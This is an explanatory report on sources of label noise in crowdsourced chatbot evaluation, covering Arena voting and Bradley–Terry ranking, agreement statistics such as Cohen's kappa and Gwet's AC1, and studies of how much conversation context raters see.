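# Label Noise in Crowdsourced Chatbot Evaluation: Sources, Detection and Reduction

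## Crowdsourced chatbot labels and what counts as noise

Crowdsourced chatbot evaluation measures how good a chatbot is by collecting judgements from many people outside the team that built it. Some are paid workers from online job marketplaces, and others are volunteers who visit a public website to try chatbots for free. In this report, "rater" means any of these people, or an expert doing the same job. Raters label items, and an item can be one reply, one conversation or a pair of replies. A label might be a score from 1 to 5, a yes or no, or a choice of the better reply. Researchers and companies then combine the labels into a score or a ranking.

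Chatbot evaluation relies on human labels because a good reply in open conversation can take many forms. Older automatic measures, which count the words a reply shares with a reference text, track human judgement only weakly, as Smith, Hsu and colleagues noted in *Human Evaluation of Conversations is an Open Problem* (2022). Newer automatic measures are themselves judged against human labels. *Challenges in Trustworthy Human Evaluation of Chatbots* (Zhao, Rush and Goyal, 2024) lists four automatic benchmarks whose makers defend them by their correlation with human votes. Errors in the votes can therefore spread to the automatic measures meant to replace human voting.

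Label noise is variation in labels that does not come from the quality the evaluators want to measure. Someone therefore has to name that quality before anyone can identify noise. A vote for an answer because it is friendlier is noise in a test of factual accuracy but good data in a test of what people like to read.

### Formats for collecting labels

Smith and colleagues, then at Facebook AI Research, compared the main evaluation formats using chatbots from before 2023. In most of these formats, a paid worker played a character, opened with "Hi!" and chatted with the bot until each had spoken six times.

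The simplest format is to rate each reply as it arrives. Workers marked whether each reply was engaging, human-like or interesting, then rated the whole conversation from 1 to 5 on similar questions at the end. Labels on single replies show where a conversation went wrong, while a rating of the whole can reflect faults that appear only across replies, such as a chatbot repeating itself or contradicting something it said earlier.

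Both of those formats show the rater one chatbot at a time. In a pairwise comparison, the rater says which of two is better. Smith and colleagues did this turn by turn: after each message, the rater saw a candidate reply from each chatbot, picked one and justified the choice in writing. The winning reply then became part of the conversation. This allows close comparison, but after a few turns both chatbots are responding to a history that neither would have produced alone.

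Raters can also compare entire conversations. In Acute-Eval, a method that Li and colleagues published in 2019, the rater reads two finished logs of conversations they took no part in and answers a question such as "Who would you prefer to talk to for a long conversation?" Researchers can reuse old logs to compare a new chatbot with an old one, and can even use logs in which a chatbot talks to itself. However, a conversation may be harder to judge from outside, and logs without a human in them are little help in assessing how a chatbot talks with people.

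No format was best overall. Turn-by-turn comparison worked well when the two chatbots clearly differed in how well their replies fitted the conversation, and whole-conversation comparison worked well when the difference only emerged over several turns. Rating one chatbot at a time worked well when two similar chatbots differed slightly in quality, for instance because one was a larger version of the other. This pattern may not hold for current chatbots, which are much more fluent, but all the formats are still in use.

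In a recent study from Upwork, a marketplace for freelancers, raters read other people's conversations. For *Evaluating Language Models in Realistic Conversational Contexts*, Subasic, Rabinovich and Chen (2026) hired professional script writers to compose dialogues, cut each one off at every turn and had language models write the next line. Raters saw the conversation so far, the script writer's line and the model's line. They scored how closely the two lines matched in content and in style, and judged whether the model's line reasonably continued the conversation. Five raters judged every line, producing 153,578 sets of scores.

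### From one reply to a published score

An open voting platform collects votes without recruiting anyone. The best known is Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, which opened in spring 2023. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) traces it to LMSYS, a collaboration between researchers at five universities. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported that the platform had about 240,000 votes from some 90,000 users by January 2024. In 2026 Arena reported a total of more than 82 million votes and more than 10 million users a month.

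When a visitor to that site types a question, the platform picks two chatbots to answer it. Their answers appear side by side as "Model A" and "Model B", and the visitor may keep talking to both before voting. There are four voting buttons, one for each chatbot, one for a tie and one marked "both are bad". The site hides the chatbots' names until the visitor votes. Chiang and colleagues chose comparisons because they thought it too hard to hold so many strangers to one grading rubric.

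The four buttons call for more than one kind of judgement. A voter can choose A over B just by comparing the two answers, but pressing "both are bad" means judging that even the better answer falls short of the voter's own standard of what is acceptable. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) builds this distinction into a small model of the voter.

Arena stores the question, the two replies, the names of the two chatbots and the vote, then discards some votes. Its *Leaderboard Changelog* mentions filters for replies that reveal which chatbot wrote them and, since September 2025, for users whose voting looks statistically abnormal. Votes cast after the names are known do not count, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Under the policy in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, a chatbot needs at least 1,000 votes to appear in the ranking.

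Arena normally collects only one label per reply, and it combines votes only for each chatbot as a whole. Studies with paid workers, by contrast, usually collect several labels per item, then average them or use the label that most raters chose. When raters are closely split, one changed label can overturn the majority.

For that it uses the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952. Each chatbot gets one number, its strength, and the gap between two strengths fixes how often one should beat the other:

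P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(b − a))

The strengths of A and B are a and b. Equal strengths give A a 50% chance of winning, a gap of 0.405 in A's favour gives 60%, and a gap of 1 gives 73%. Only the gaps affect these chances, so the analyst can set one chatbot's strength to zero and measure the others relative to it. Fitting the model means finding the strengths that make the recorded votes as probable as possible.

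Because the gaps between chatbots' scores add up, the model can also predict results for pairs that voters have never compared. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the model predicts that A will beat C 69% of the time. Real votes may not follow this pattern, so Chiang and colleagues calculate their margins of error with a method that remains usable when the model is only an approximation.

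The platform does not show all pairs of chatbots equally often. In its early period it favoured evenly matched pairs, where a vote is more informative. The fit also corrects for this by giving more weight to votes on pairs the platform was less likely to show.

The public sees a score, a confidence interval (the range of values that the votes leave plausible) and a rank. LMArena's *Arena-Rank*, a post that introduced the company's ranking software, printed a sample computed from a public set of votes. The chatbot grok-4-0709 came third, with a score of 1093, plus or minus 15. The company also publishes a rank spread. A chatbot's best possible rank is one place below all the chatbots whose intervals lie entirely above its own. Its worst possible rank is one place below all the other chatbots whose intervals reach above the bottom of its own. Among the ten chatbots in the sample, this rule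 gives grok-4-0709 a spread from second to eighth.

### Random error and systematic bias

That interval covers only the uncertainty that shrinks as votes accumulate. Suppose chatbot A's true win rate against B is 60%, and 10% of voters pick at random without reading the answers. The attentive 90% contribute 54 percentage points to A's result (0.9 × 60) and the random voters contribute 5 (0.1 × 50), so A's measured win rate is 59%.

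The coin tosses are random error, meaning noise with no consistent direction. With 100 votes, A's observed share will typically land within about five points of 59%, and with 10,000 votes, within about half a point. More votes won't bring the share back to 60%, though, because a fixed proportion of coin tosses pulls every lead a little towards 50–50. In Bradley–Terry terms, the gap narrows from 0.405 to 0.364. But the tosses favour neither chatbot, so A still finishes ahead given enough votes.

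Now suppose that no one votes at random, but being on the left adds five percentage points to a chatbot's score. If A is always on the left, it scores 65% instead of the 60% it deserves, and more votes only give a more precise estimate of the wrong figure. This is systematic bias, and unlike random voting, it can make the weaker chatbot win. A chatbot that deserves 48% would score 53% if it were always on the left.

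Showing each chatbot equally often on the left and right removes position bias from its overall score. A scores 65% on the left and 55% on the right, so it averages 60% if half its battles are on each side. Smith and colleagues randomised the order of the two replies, which balances the positions over many comparisons. The preference for the left still affects individual votes, but as random error, which more votes can average away.

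Since May 2026, Arena's rankings have included votes from a tenth of its ordinary one-chatbot sessions, which it converts into battles partway through. Arena found that voters in these battles favoured the left-hand model and models from the same company as the one that had written the earlier part of the conversation. It added a term for each bias to the Bradley–Terry fit to keep them from distorting the estimates of the chatbots' strengths. This correction works only for biases that someone has thought to look for. Shuffling positions doesn't remove biases that are unrelated to position. If raters prefer cheerful answers, for example, a cheerful chatbot has an advantage on either side of the screen.

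The promise that random error shrinks also assumes independent labels. A thousand votes from one enthusiast mostly record one enthusiast's taste.

### Measuring agreement

When several raters label the same items, researchers usually report how much they agree. Percent agreement is the share of items on which two raters gave the same label. It is easy to understand, but chance agreement can inflate it. For example, two raters who each label 93% of replies good at random will agree on about 87% of them.

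Cohen's kappa corrects for that. James (2026), in *Counting on Consensus*, a guide to agreement measures for language research, gives the formula:

κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ)

Pₒ is the observed agreement. Pₑ is the agreement expected by chance if each rater labeled at random, using each label at their own usual rate. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means the raters agree less often than expected by chance.

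Suppose two raters label the same 100 replies as good or bad. They both call 88 replies good and 2 bad. Only the first rater calls another 5 good, and only the second calls the remaining 5 good, so they agree on 90 replies. Each rater said "good" 93 times and "bad" 7 times, so the agreement expected by chance is 0.93 × 0.93 + 0.07 × 0.07, or about 0.87. Kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23 when calculated from the unrounded values. That is low on the usual verbal scale, where "moderate" starts at 0.41, even though the raters agreed on 90% of the replies.

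Kappa is low here because the labels are skewed. The two raters called nearly every reply good, so they would have agreed on 87% of replies by chance, which leaves only 13 percentage points for agreement beyond chance. They agreed on 90%, gaining 3 of those 13 points. If they had agreed on 45 good replies and 45 bad ones, with the same ten disagreements, chance agreement would have been only 50% and kappa would have been 0.80.

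| Measure | 88 good, 2 bad, 10 split | 45 good, 45 bad, 10 split |
|---|---|---|
| Percent agreement | 90% | 90% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0.23 | 0.80 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.24 | 0.80 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.89 | 0.80 |

This often happens in chatbot evaluation because most replies are now acceptable. In the Upwork data, raters found every real model's replies reasonable well over 80% of the time. *Move Fast and Mend Things* (2026), a study of public commentary on AI harms, contains the extreme case. Kappa was exactly 0.000 on some sets of items because one of the two raters used the same label throughout. If one rater always says "good", the observed and expected agreement both equal the other rater's rate of saying "good", so the numerator of kappa is zero.

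Gwet's AC1 is a popular alternative to kappa when labels are skewed. It uses the same formula as kappa but estimates chance agreement differently. For two labels, the expected agreement is 2p(1 − p), where p is the overall share of one label. In the skewed case, this gives 0.13 instead of kappa's 0.87, and AC1 is 0.89. *Whose Safety?* (2026) reports AC1 beside kappa for this reason. In *Who's Asking?*, Kaur, Ayad and colleagues (2025) used AC1 for three hired raters who judged whether simulated questions to a chatbot were believable. Most were, and the AC1 values ranged from 0.63 to 0.99.

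A higher agreement coefficient is not necessarily more accurate. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites a warning from the statisticians Vach and Gerke that AC1 uses a different model of chance, so it measures something different from kappa and does not correct it. The worked example supports their warning. Twelve replies received a bad rating from at least one rater, but only 2 of those received one from both. Kappa's low value of 0.23 is therefore the better guide if the purpose is to find bad replies, but it is too pessimistic if the purpose is to estimate the share of good replies, which both raters put at 93%. With percent agreement, kappa and the raw counts, a reader can work out which situation applies.

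Kappa in its basic form handles two raters and unordered labels, and crowdsourcing rarely looks like that. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to larger groups, provided every item has the same number of labels. Krippendorff's alpha is more flexible still. It works from disagreement:

α = 1 − Dₒ / Dₑ

Krippendorff's alpha is 1 − Dₒ/Dₑ, where Dₒ is the observed disagreement and Dₑ is the disagreement expected by chance. It works with any number of raters and allows missing ratings. The analyst also chooses how much weight each disagreement gets. With squared distances on a five-point scale, a 4 against a 5 counts as 1, and a 1 against a 5 counts as 16. With binary good/bad labels, alpha behaves much like kappa, and skewed label frequencies lower it in the same way.

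The standard measure for numerical ratings is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in ratings that comes from real differences between items. The rest comes from differences between raters and random error. Its versions can give quite different results for the same data. If one rater always scores replies a point lower than another, a version that measures consistency ignores the offset because both raters put the replies in the same order, while a version that measures absolute agreement treats it as disagreement.

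James also distinguishes the reliability of a single rater from that of an average over several. If single ratings have an intraclass correlation of 0.30, the average of five has one of about 0.68 under the usual assumptions. Individually unreliable raters can therefore produce a usable average, as long as their errors are independent. Averaging does not reduce a bias that all the raters share, and such a bias may even raise their agreement.

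### Mistakes, honest disagreement and validity

Agreement between raters can be low without anyone having made a mistake, for example when they read carefully but prefer different poems. A rater who overlooks a false date in a reply, however, has made an error, and would admit it when shown the date. Zhao and colleagues make a similar distinction when they sort doubtful votes on open platforms into three groups. Apathetic votes are cast at random, adversarial votes are cast to promote a favoured chatbot, and arbitrary votes are sincere votes on questions where people apply different criteria. They argue that arbitrary votes are not noise. An even split is informative if it occurs because two chatbots are equally good at something.

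Mistakes are hard to tell apart from genuine disagreement in real data, especially in Arena, where each item gets only one vote. Chiang and colleagues therefore had to collect second opinions themselves. They randomly selected 160 battles between GPT-4-Turbo and Llama-2-13B, along with battles between GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo, and gave them to graduate students, who checked facts online and spent three to five minutes on each. The crowd agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time. The experts agreed with each other 90% of the time on the first pairing and 79% on the second. Chiang and colleagues attributed the disagreement between experts mostly to questions with no single right answer, and the remaining 5 to 10 points of disagreement between the crowd and the experts mostly to mistakes by the crowd.

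The split is plausible, but the figures only partly support it. On the second pairing, the crowd agreed with one expert 83% of the time, more often than the two experts agreed with each other. The stronger model's win rate is better evidence of crowd error. GPT-4-Turbo won 81% of its battles with Llama-2-13B by the crowd's votes, and 87% and 89% by the experts'. Inattention could explain the smaller lead, since it would take only a little under a fifth of the crowd voting at random to produce it. The crowd could also care less than the experts do about factual errors. The experiment also compared a strong model with two clearly weaker ones, at a time when such gaps were common. Today's leading models are closely matched, so voters should have fewer chances to make obvious mistakes, and taste should have more influence on their votes.

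High agreement is also limited as evidence, because it supports the reliability of labels but not their validity. James draws the standard distinction between reliability, which is how consistently raters apply a scheme, and validity, which is whether the resulting labels measure what they are supposed to. The Upwork instructions illustrate the difference. They told raters to give an unreadable line a 3 out of 5 for matching the content of the script writer's line, and to give a 1 to a line with no overlap in content. Five raters who followed these instructions would agree perfectly on both lines, but they would score gibberish higher than a fluent reply on another subject.

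Evidence that the labels are valid has to come from something other than agreement among raters. Subasic and colleagues mixed two kinds of line in with the models' responses: the script writer's own line in different words, and a line chosen at random. Raters scored the reworded lines highest and the random lines lowest, so the labels contain some real signal. But almost any attentive reader would pass this test, so it doesn't show whether the labels can separate two good models. Agreement across the whole dataset was modest, with an average kappa of 0.33 and all five raters agreeing on about a quarter of the items.

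The validity of an open platform's scores depends on what they are used to claim. Chiang and colleagues expected their voters to be mainly hobbyists and researchers who like trying out new models, and they noted that the votes measure helpfulness but not safety. There is a strong case that an Arena score is valid as a record of which answers such people prefer on questions they chose to type. The case is weaker for using it as a measure of accuracy, because voters don't have to check facts before voting.

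## How much of the conversation the rater sees

A reply that reads well on its own can be a poor answer to the conversation it came from. If a user has just turned down *The Matrix* and a chatbot recommends it again, a rater who sees only the recommendation has no reason to mark it down. The same rater would probably give a lower score after seeing the refusal. This is a context effect, meaning that the label for the same reply changes with what else the rater sees. That context may be the earlier messages, a summary of them, or the user's next message.

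When evaluators want to know how well a reply served the user, changes in ratings caused by how much of the conversation raters see count as noise, because showing raters less of it doesn't change how well the reply served the user.

### Too little evidence or too much reading

To save raters' time and attention, evaluators often pick out a few replies from a conversation and show each one with only the messages just before it. Someone who labels every reply in a long dialogue has to remember what the user asked for, what the chatbot offered and what the user refused, and raters forget these details when they are tired.

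When raters see only part of a conversation, how much they miss depends on how people spread a request over it. Tannenbaum (2026), in *The Prompt Is Not the Query*, measured this in 7,463 conversations from PRISM, a public collection of chats between people and language models. Tannenbaum used word-matching rules to search each user message for nine kinds of content, such as a budget, a location, a comparison or a correction. In 44.8% of the conversations, the user's last message left out at least one kind that had appeared earlier. The share was 26.3% in conversations with two user messages and 71.0% in those with five or more.

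The rules don't detect whether an early remark still mattered by the end, so these figures overstate how often a cropped view would mislead a rater. In some cases, though, it clearly would. In an example Tannenbaum made up, a shopper asks for a light laptop for travel, then adds that it must cost under $900 and have good Linux support, and finally writes "Not that one. Which is better?" A rater couldn't judge the answer to the last message without seeing the first two.

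Shortening dialogues to make them easier to rate can remove information that raters need. *Educators' Perceptions of Large Language Models as Tutors* (2025) compares human and AI tutors using conversations that sometimes ran to 60 turns. The researchers cut every dialogue to five turns, citing the limits of working memory. Some of the shortened dialogues held too little to judge, so the researchers let raters mark two tutors as equal but asked them to do so sparingly. A tie in that data can mean that the tutors were equally good or that the rater couldn't tell.

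When dialogues are short, raters can see everything said so far. Subasic and colleagues showed raters the full history of dialogues that averaged about 11 turns, and the text on screen averaged 560 characters, or roughly a hundred words.

### The film-recommendation experiment

In *Context Does Matter*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) kept the replies fixed and varied how much of the conversation raters saw. The replies came from 40 dialogues in ReDial, a 2018 dataset in which one person looks for a film and another recommends some, so people wrote the "system" replies too. The dialogues typically had 10 or 11 messages, averaging 14 words each.

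The researchers hired 78 workers in the United States through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Three workers judged each reply on each quality in each condition, and the majority decided the final label. As attention checks, workers had to count the messages and name the last film in the reply. The researchers rejected a tenth of the tasks and collected new labels for them.

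For relevance, the workers said whether the recommended film met the user's request, yes or no. For usefulness, they also saw the user's next message and rated how much the reply helped this particular user on a three-level scale. In every condition, they saw the reply and the user message it answered. The first three conditions added zero, three or seven earlier messages, and Siro and colleagues treat seven as the full context. Three further conditions replaced the earlier messages with a short substitute.

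| Shown besides the current exchange | Kappa, relevance | Kappa, usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Three earlier messages | 0.61 | 0.68 |
| Seven earlier messages | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| User's first stated request | 0.75 | 0.71 |
| Summary by GPT-4 | 0.60 | 0.63 |
| User's goal as worded by GPT-4 | 0.51 | 0.53 |

Raters who saw no earlier messages called more replies relevant, and more replies useful, than raters with context did. Siro and colleagues think these raters gave a reply the benefit of the doubt when they had no grounds to criticize it, for instance when the user's request resembled an earlier one that the raters couldn't see. The relevance scale had only two values, so raters who couldn't tell whether a reply was relevant still had to pick one.

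This generosity is a systematic bias, so adding raters won't remove it. It probably helps chatbots that lose track of what the user said more than chatbots that keep track, because raters with a cropped view don't see the earlier messages that would show when a chatbot has lost track.

Usefulness labels changed far more than relevance labels when raters saw the full context instead of none. The final relevance label stayed the same for 61% of replies, and the final usefulness label for 14.63%, or about six in 40. (Six in 41 gives 14.63%, so the paper's count seems to be off by one.) Labels spread evenly and at random over three levels would match a third of the time, so the earlier messages seem to have pushed raters in a consistent direction, which fits the drop in generosity.

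Yet within each of these two conditions the raters agreed fairly well about usefulness, with kappas of 0.64 and 0.56. If each reply has one correct usefulness label, both groups can be right only where their labels match. Their accuracy rates then add up to at most 114.63%, so the less accurate group, which kappa can't identify, was right at most 57% of the time.

Kappas calculated from only forty replies are also imprecise. With two raters and evenly split yes-or-no labels, a kappa of 0.6 on 40 items has a standard error of about 0.13, and a third rater reduces that only somewhat. Siro and colleagues report that every kappa was significantly better than chance, but this doesn't establish that the kappas differ from one another. The steady rise for relevance is believable, but the fall for usefulness from 0.68 to 0.56 could be due to chance.

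### Why relevance and usefulness behave differently

If the fall is real, the most likely cause is the user's next message. Relevance raters only had to judge whether the film fitted the request, and users in ReDial tend to state their preference early and stick to it. Seeing more of the conversation made raters more likely to see that preference and gave them more evidence on the same question, so agreement rose.

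Usefulness raters already had strong evidence without any history, because the user's next message often gave a verdict on the film. That explains why they agreed better than relevance raters when neither group saw earlier messages. The full history could then contradict the verdict. Siro and colleagues describe replies that repeat a film already mentioned in the conversation, after which the user expresses an intention to watch it. A rater who goes by the history will call the reply useless, and one who goes by the user's reaction will call it useful. Both have read carefully, and the instructions didn't settle which evidence should win. (A request whose purpose is unstated can divide careful raters too, however much of the conversation they see.)

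Fatigue is a poor explanation, because seven messages of 14 words come to about a hundred words, which takes less than a minute to read. The experiment therefore tests what happens when raters have too little evidence, but hardly what happens when they have too much to read. Current chatbots can write several hundred words in one reply, so seven of their messages would take much longer to read.

### Replacing the history with a request or a summary

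The simplest substitute produced the highest agreement in the study. Siro and colleagues searched each dialogue for common phrases such as "looking for" and "recommend me" to find the first message in which the user asked for a film or stated a preference. Raters who saw that message beside the current exchange reached kappas of 0.75 for relevance and 0.71 for usefulness.

GPT-4's summaries had less effect, raising the kappa for relevance from 0.53 to 0.60 and leaving the kappa for usefulness almost unchanged (0.63, compared with 0.64 when nothing was added). Adding a one-sentence statement of the user's goal, also written by GPT-4, gave lower kappas than adding nothing. Siro and colleagues had regenerated 15 summaries that mentioned fewer than two-thirds of the films in the dialogue. But raters complained that the summaries didn't convey the user's emotion, and the researchers found that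 GPT-4 sometimes got the order of events wrong.

Raters who see only the user's first request can agree because they all judge replies against the same sentence, even if the user has since changed their mind. Their higher kappas therefore don't show that evaluators should leave out the rest of the conversation. The label counts may be a sign of this problem. Raters with the first request found 60% of replies not useful, while raters with a summary found 45% not useful. Siro and colleagues suspect that the label the first group agreed on was not always the most accurate. They had no ratings from the people who took part in the dialogues, and they say that this prevents them from naming a best way to present the history.

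The first request worked in ReDial partly because users there seldom changed what they wanted. Elsewhere, users often add requirements as they go. Tannenbaum followed 1,283 PRISM conversations with at least five user messages. Of those in which the rules found any of the nine kinds of content, only 12.2% had every kind present in the first message. In the laptop example, a rater who had seen only "a light laptop for travel" would still approve a $2,000 machine after the user's third message.

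Summaries can keep up with such changes, but they lose detail. Tannenbaum (2026) estimated this loss in *Beyond the Final Prompt*, though with a language model writing answers instead of raters labelling them. In each of 180 conversations, the model answered the user's last message three times: once with the whole conversation, once with the last message alone, and once with the last message and a summary of at most 160 words. A second model then judged whether the answers differed enough to change what the user would do. An estimated 44.7% of answers written from the last message alone differed that much from the answer written with the whole conversation, as did 30.8% of those written with the summary.

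The model wrote each version only once, so some of these differences would have appeared even with identical input. The 13.9-point gap between the two rates is safer evidence than either rate alone. The shortfall in average quality shrank from 0.49 to 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 4. A summary can therefore lead to a good but different answer. Tannenbaum suggests that summaries drop the order in which the user rejected options, or make it seem that the user accepted a chatbot's suggestion. A rater needs those details to check whether a reply respects an earlier refusal.

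### The user's next message

Siro and colleagues examined the follow-up message separately in a second study. In their opening example, a user asks for a film that is light but thought-provoking, similar to *Inception* or *The Grand Budapest Hotel*. The system suggests *The Matrix*, and the user replies that this isn't what they had in mind and asks for films by Christopher Nolan. A rater needs this reply to tell which part of the original request mattered most.

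In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Dialogue Systems*, Siro, Aliannejadi and de Rijke (2024) took 100 exchanges from ReDial and hired 84 Mechanical Turk workers. They randomly chose which workers saw the user's next message. Workers scored each reply from 0 to 100 on relevance, usefulness, interestingness and the quality of its explanation. Two experts separately rated how satisfied the user would be.

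When workers could see the next message, the median usefulness score fell from 70 to 56. Workers who couldn't see it had scored usefulness much as they scored relevance, apparently because they had nothing else to go on. Those who could see it gave fewer very low scores as well as fewer high ones, since a film that didn't fit the request sometimes pleased the user anyway. Agreement fell slightly, with kappa going from 0.59 to 0.56, but the labels improved when judged against the experts' satisfaction ratings, whose correlation with the workers' usefulness scores rose from 0.55 to 0.66. The experts were not the users either, so this rise shows that workers moved closer to expert opinion, which may have been wrong about some users.

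Showing workers the user's next message made their relevance ratings worse. Kappa fell from 0.70 to 0.57, and the correlation with the experts fell from 0.56 to 0.51. Some workers gave high relevance scores to films that had nothing to do with the request because the user accepted them, and low scores to fitting films that the user disliked for some other reason. It makes sense to show the follow-up when workers are judging whether the reply helped this user, and to hide it when they are judging whether the reply answered the request.

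The researchers also argue that seeing the user's follow-up helps raters agree about unclear requests, but their numbers are weak evidence for this. They took the 48 to 50 exchanges with above-median disagreement among workers who hadn't seen the follow-up, and counted how many had below-median disagreement among workers who had. For usefulness, 22 did, but about 24 would be expected by chance, since half of all exchanges fall below the median. The individual cases they describe, such as a vague request that the user then narrows down, are more persuasive than the count.

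GPT-3.5, which Siro and colleagues tested on the same exchanges, didn't benefit. The correlation between its usefulness scores and the experts' ratings fell from 0.45 to 0.41. That model is old, but recent work finds that far stronger judges also miss what a user's follow-up would have revealed. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, collected real conversations in which the user had objected to a reply. A language model rewrote each reply twice, once after reading the objection and once without it. The researchers kept the cases in which only the first rewrite dealt with the objection, and asked Gemini 3.1 Pro which rewrite was better without showing it the objection. Gemini chose the rewrite that dealt with the objection in 34% of cases when a large model had done the rewriting and 54% when a small one had. It could also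 declare a tie, so not all of the rest were wrong choices.

These percentages depend on another model's decisions about which rewrites had dealt with the objection, and those decisions agreed poorly with human checks on the real conversations (kappa 0.24). Agreement was much higher (kappa 0.81) on a second dataset, in which Don-Yehiya and colleagues had planted the errors themselves, for example by deleting the condition that limits a database command to inactive accounts. The judge chose the corrected reply in 54.6% of cases for the large model and 80.9% for the small one. A human rater who sees only a question and two polished answers has the same handicap, at least when the user noticed a fault that the rater would not.

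Raters who see the complete transcript still have to guess what the user felt. For *Persona-Guided LLM Agents for Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2026), paid raters read 175 pairs of dialogues and said which system the user would find more satisfying, or that the two were about the same. The two raters who judged each pair agreed 47.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.189. *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025) made the comparison that the film experiment lacked, though for written posts instead of chats. It asked people which of 27 emotions they had meant to express in their posts, then compared their answers with the majority labels of outside raters. Kappa ranged from 0 to 0.45 depending on the emotion. If the aim is to learn what the user felt, it is better to ask the user. Open voting platforms do this, since the voter wrote the messages.

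### Conversations too long to read

Cropping matters more in longer conversations. *Context-Driven Incremental Compression for Multi-Turn Dialogue Generation* (2026) used a language model to identify which earlier messages in long chats between people helped explain the final reply. Helpful messages ten or more turns back were common. The method may overcount conversations with these distant links, because a long chat has many old messages and mislabeling just one as helpful is enough for the chat to count. Still, a rater who sees only the last three or four messages would miss any such link.

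In the most extreme cases, no rater reads the whole conversation. *Beyond a Million Tokens* (2025), which introduces a test of chatbots' long-term memory, had two raters score very long generated conversations for coherence, realism and depth. Reading them in full was impractical, so the researchers told the raters to begin with the first 25 turns to get to know the theme and flow. Those turns may be enough to judge whether the user sounds natural, but they are weak evidence of coherence, because a chatbot can contradict on turn 400 what it said on turn 30, and a rater has to read both turns to notice.

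A compromise is to show raters a summary of the earlier conversation and the exact words of the most recent turns. *CIG* (2026) did this for discussions between people, in which raters scored how much each contribution added. The screen showed a running summary and the three preceding contributions on the left, and the contribution to be scored on the right. Raters worked through four segments of a session in order, so they also built up their own memory of it. The paper reports moderate to high agreement, but the researchers dropped ten of their 88 raters for agreeing too little with the others, which raises agreement under any layout.

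Researchers who must crop conversations can at least check whether the crop affects their conclusions. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026), a study of AI companions in conversations with vulnerable people, used a language model to label what users and chatbots were doing. A second model then relabeled a fifth of the dialogues with 4, 8, 12 and then 16 turns visible. The finding that the chatbots probed less over time held at every length. The same check with human raters would cost more, but a small sample would be enough to reveal a shift as large as the one in the film experiment.

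### Labelling each turn before the whole dialogue

An interface can also affect how much of the conversation raters read. Showing all of it helps little if they skip to the rating buttons. For the thesis *Personalization and Evaluation of Conversational Information Access* (Joko, 2026), workers had to rate every chatbot reply in a dialogue before rating the dialogue as a whole. They scored each reply for relevance and interestingness, then the dialogue on five qualities, including whether the chatbot understood the user and whether the user finally accepted a suggestion.

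This forced order makes workers go through the conversation once, at the user's pace, before they give an overall verdict. It may also make the verdict depend less on the last few turns, which are freshest in memory. Workers first had to pass a quiz on the definitions of the qualities, and Joko excluded those who agreed with experts on fewer than 30% of the hidden test items. In all, 109 workers labelled 467 conversations between people and nine film-recommending chatbots. Each label took about eight seconds.

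Krippendorff's alpha averaged 0.436 over the seven qualities, compared with 0.327 for an older set of labels for the same qualities. Joko takes the difference as a sign of better labels. Agreement on the overall impression rose most, from 0.321 to 0.572, while agreement on whether the chatbot tried to interest the user in something new fell slightly.

The comparison wasn't controlled, so the turn-by-turn order alone can't explain the higher agreement. The quiz and the exclusions would raise agreement by themselves. The dialogues also differed, since the older labels covered conversations between two people, while Joko's covered nine chatbots of very uneven quality. Raters agree more easily when some items are clearly bad, and alpha rises with the spread between items even if the raters are no more careful. A fair test would give the same dialogues to two randomly assigned groups of workers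 and have only one group label the turns first. It would also show whether workers who have just scored five replies simply average those scores when they rate the whole dialogue.

Agreement figures from other turn-first designs have similar complications. In *Interpersonal Memory Matters* (2025), raters could see the history and a topic summary while they scored each chatbot message, and they then assessed the session. Their kappa was 0.70, but the researchers reviewed the labels daily and sent back any batch with agreement below 0.6, which ensured fairly high agreement.

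Labelling every turn also limits how long the conversations can be. Participants in *AttuneBench* (2026), a test of chatbots' emotional intelligence, had to tag shifts in mood at every turn, answer a set of yes-or-no questions, write an ideal reply and compare three alternatives. The minimum length was five or six turns, and only 38 of the 200 conversations went beyond six. The researchers attribute this to the work required at each turn and acknowledge that the short length limits what the test can measure about longer conversations.

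## Question wording, rating scales and reference examples

Even when raters read the whole conversation, the question, instructions and rating scale can add noise to their labels. Raters may judge different things if the question is vague, instructions can hint at an answer, and two raters who think equally well of a reply may give it a 3 and a 4. Some evaluators also show raters an anchor, a number or example that shifts later judgements towards it.

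### Wording the question

Evaluators who ask only whether a reply is good leave each rater to decide what "good" means. Naming a specific quality helps, but some definitions leave more to the rater's judgment than others. In *Studying the Effects of Cognitive Biases in Evaluation of Conversational Agents*, Santhanam, Karduni and Shaikh (2020) had crowdworkers rate chatbot replies for readability and coherence. They defined a readable reply as fluent, grammatical, easy to understand and free of consecutive repeated words. A coherent reply only had to be relevant to the topic and context, which takes more judgment to assess than whether a word is repeated. In three of the study's four groups, workers rated readability more consistently than coherence.

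Evaluators can also test several wordings and keep the one that raters agree on most. Li, Weston and Roller (2019) did this in *ACUTE-EVAL* for their method of comparing whole conversations, testing 13 questions about how engaging, interesting, human or knowledgeable a speaker was. Workers compared a conversation between two people with one between a person and a weak chatbot that kept repeating itself. Each question got about 20 answers, all about the same hand-picked pair of conversations. The questions about knowledge used a different pair from the rest.

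Li and colleagues found that agreement, meaning the share of workers who gave the more popular answer, varied with the wording of the question. It was 81.5% when workers chose which speaker was more interesting to talk to, but 69.6% when they chose which was more boring, even though one question is the reverse of the other. Agreement was highest, at 86.7%, when the researchers told workers to suppose that one speaker was interesting and the other boring, and then asked who was more interesting. They kept that version.

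With 20 answers per question, though, the gap between 86.7% and 69.6% has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so it could be due to chance. The highest of several noisy results also tends to be above its true value.

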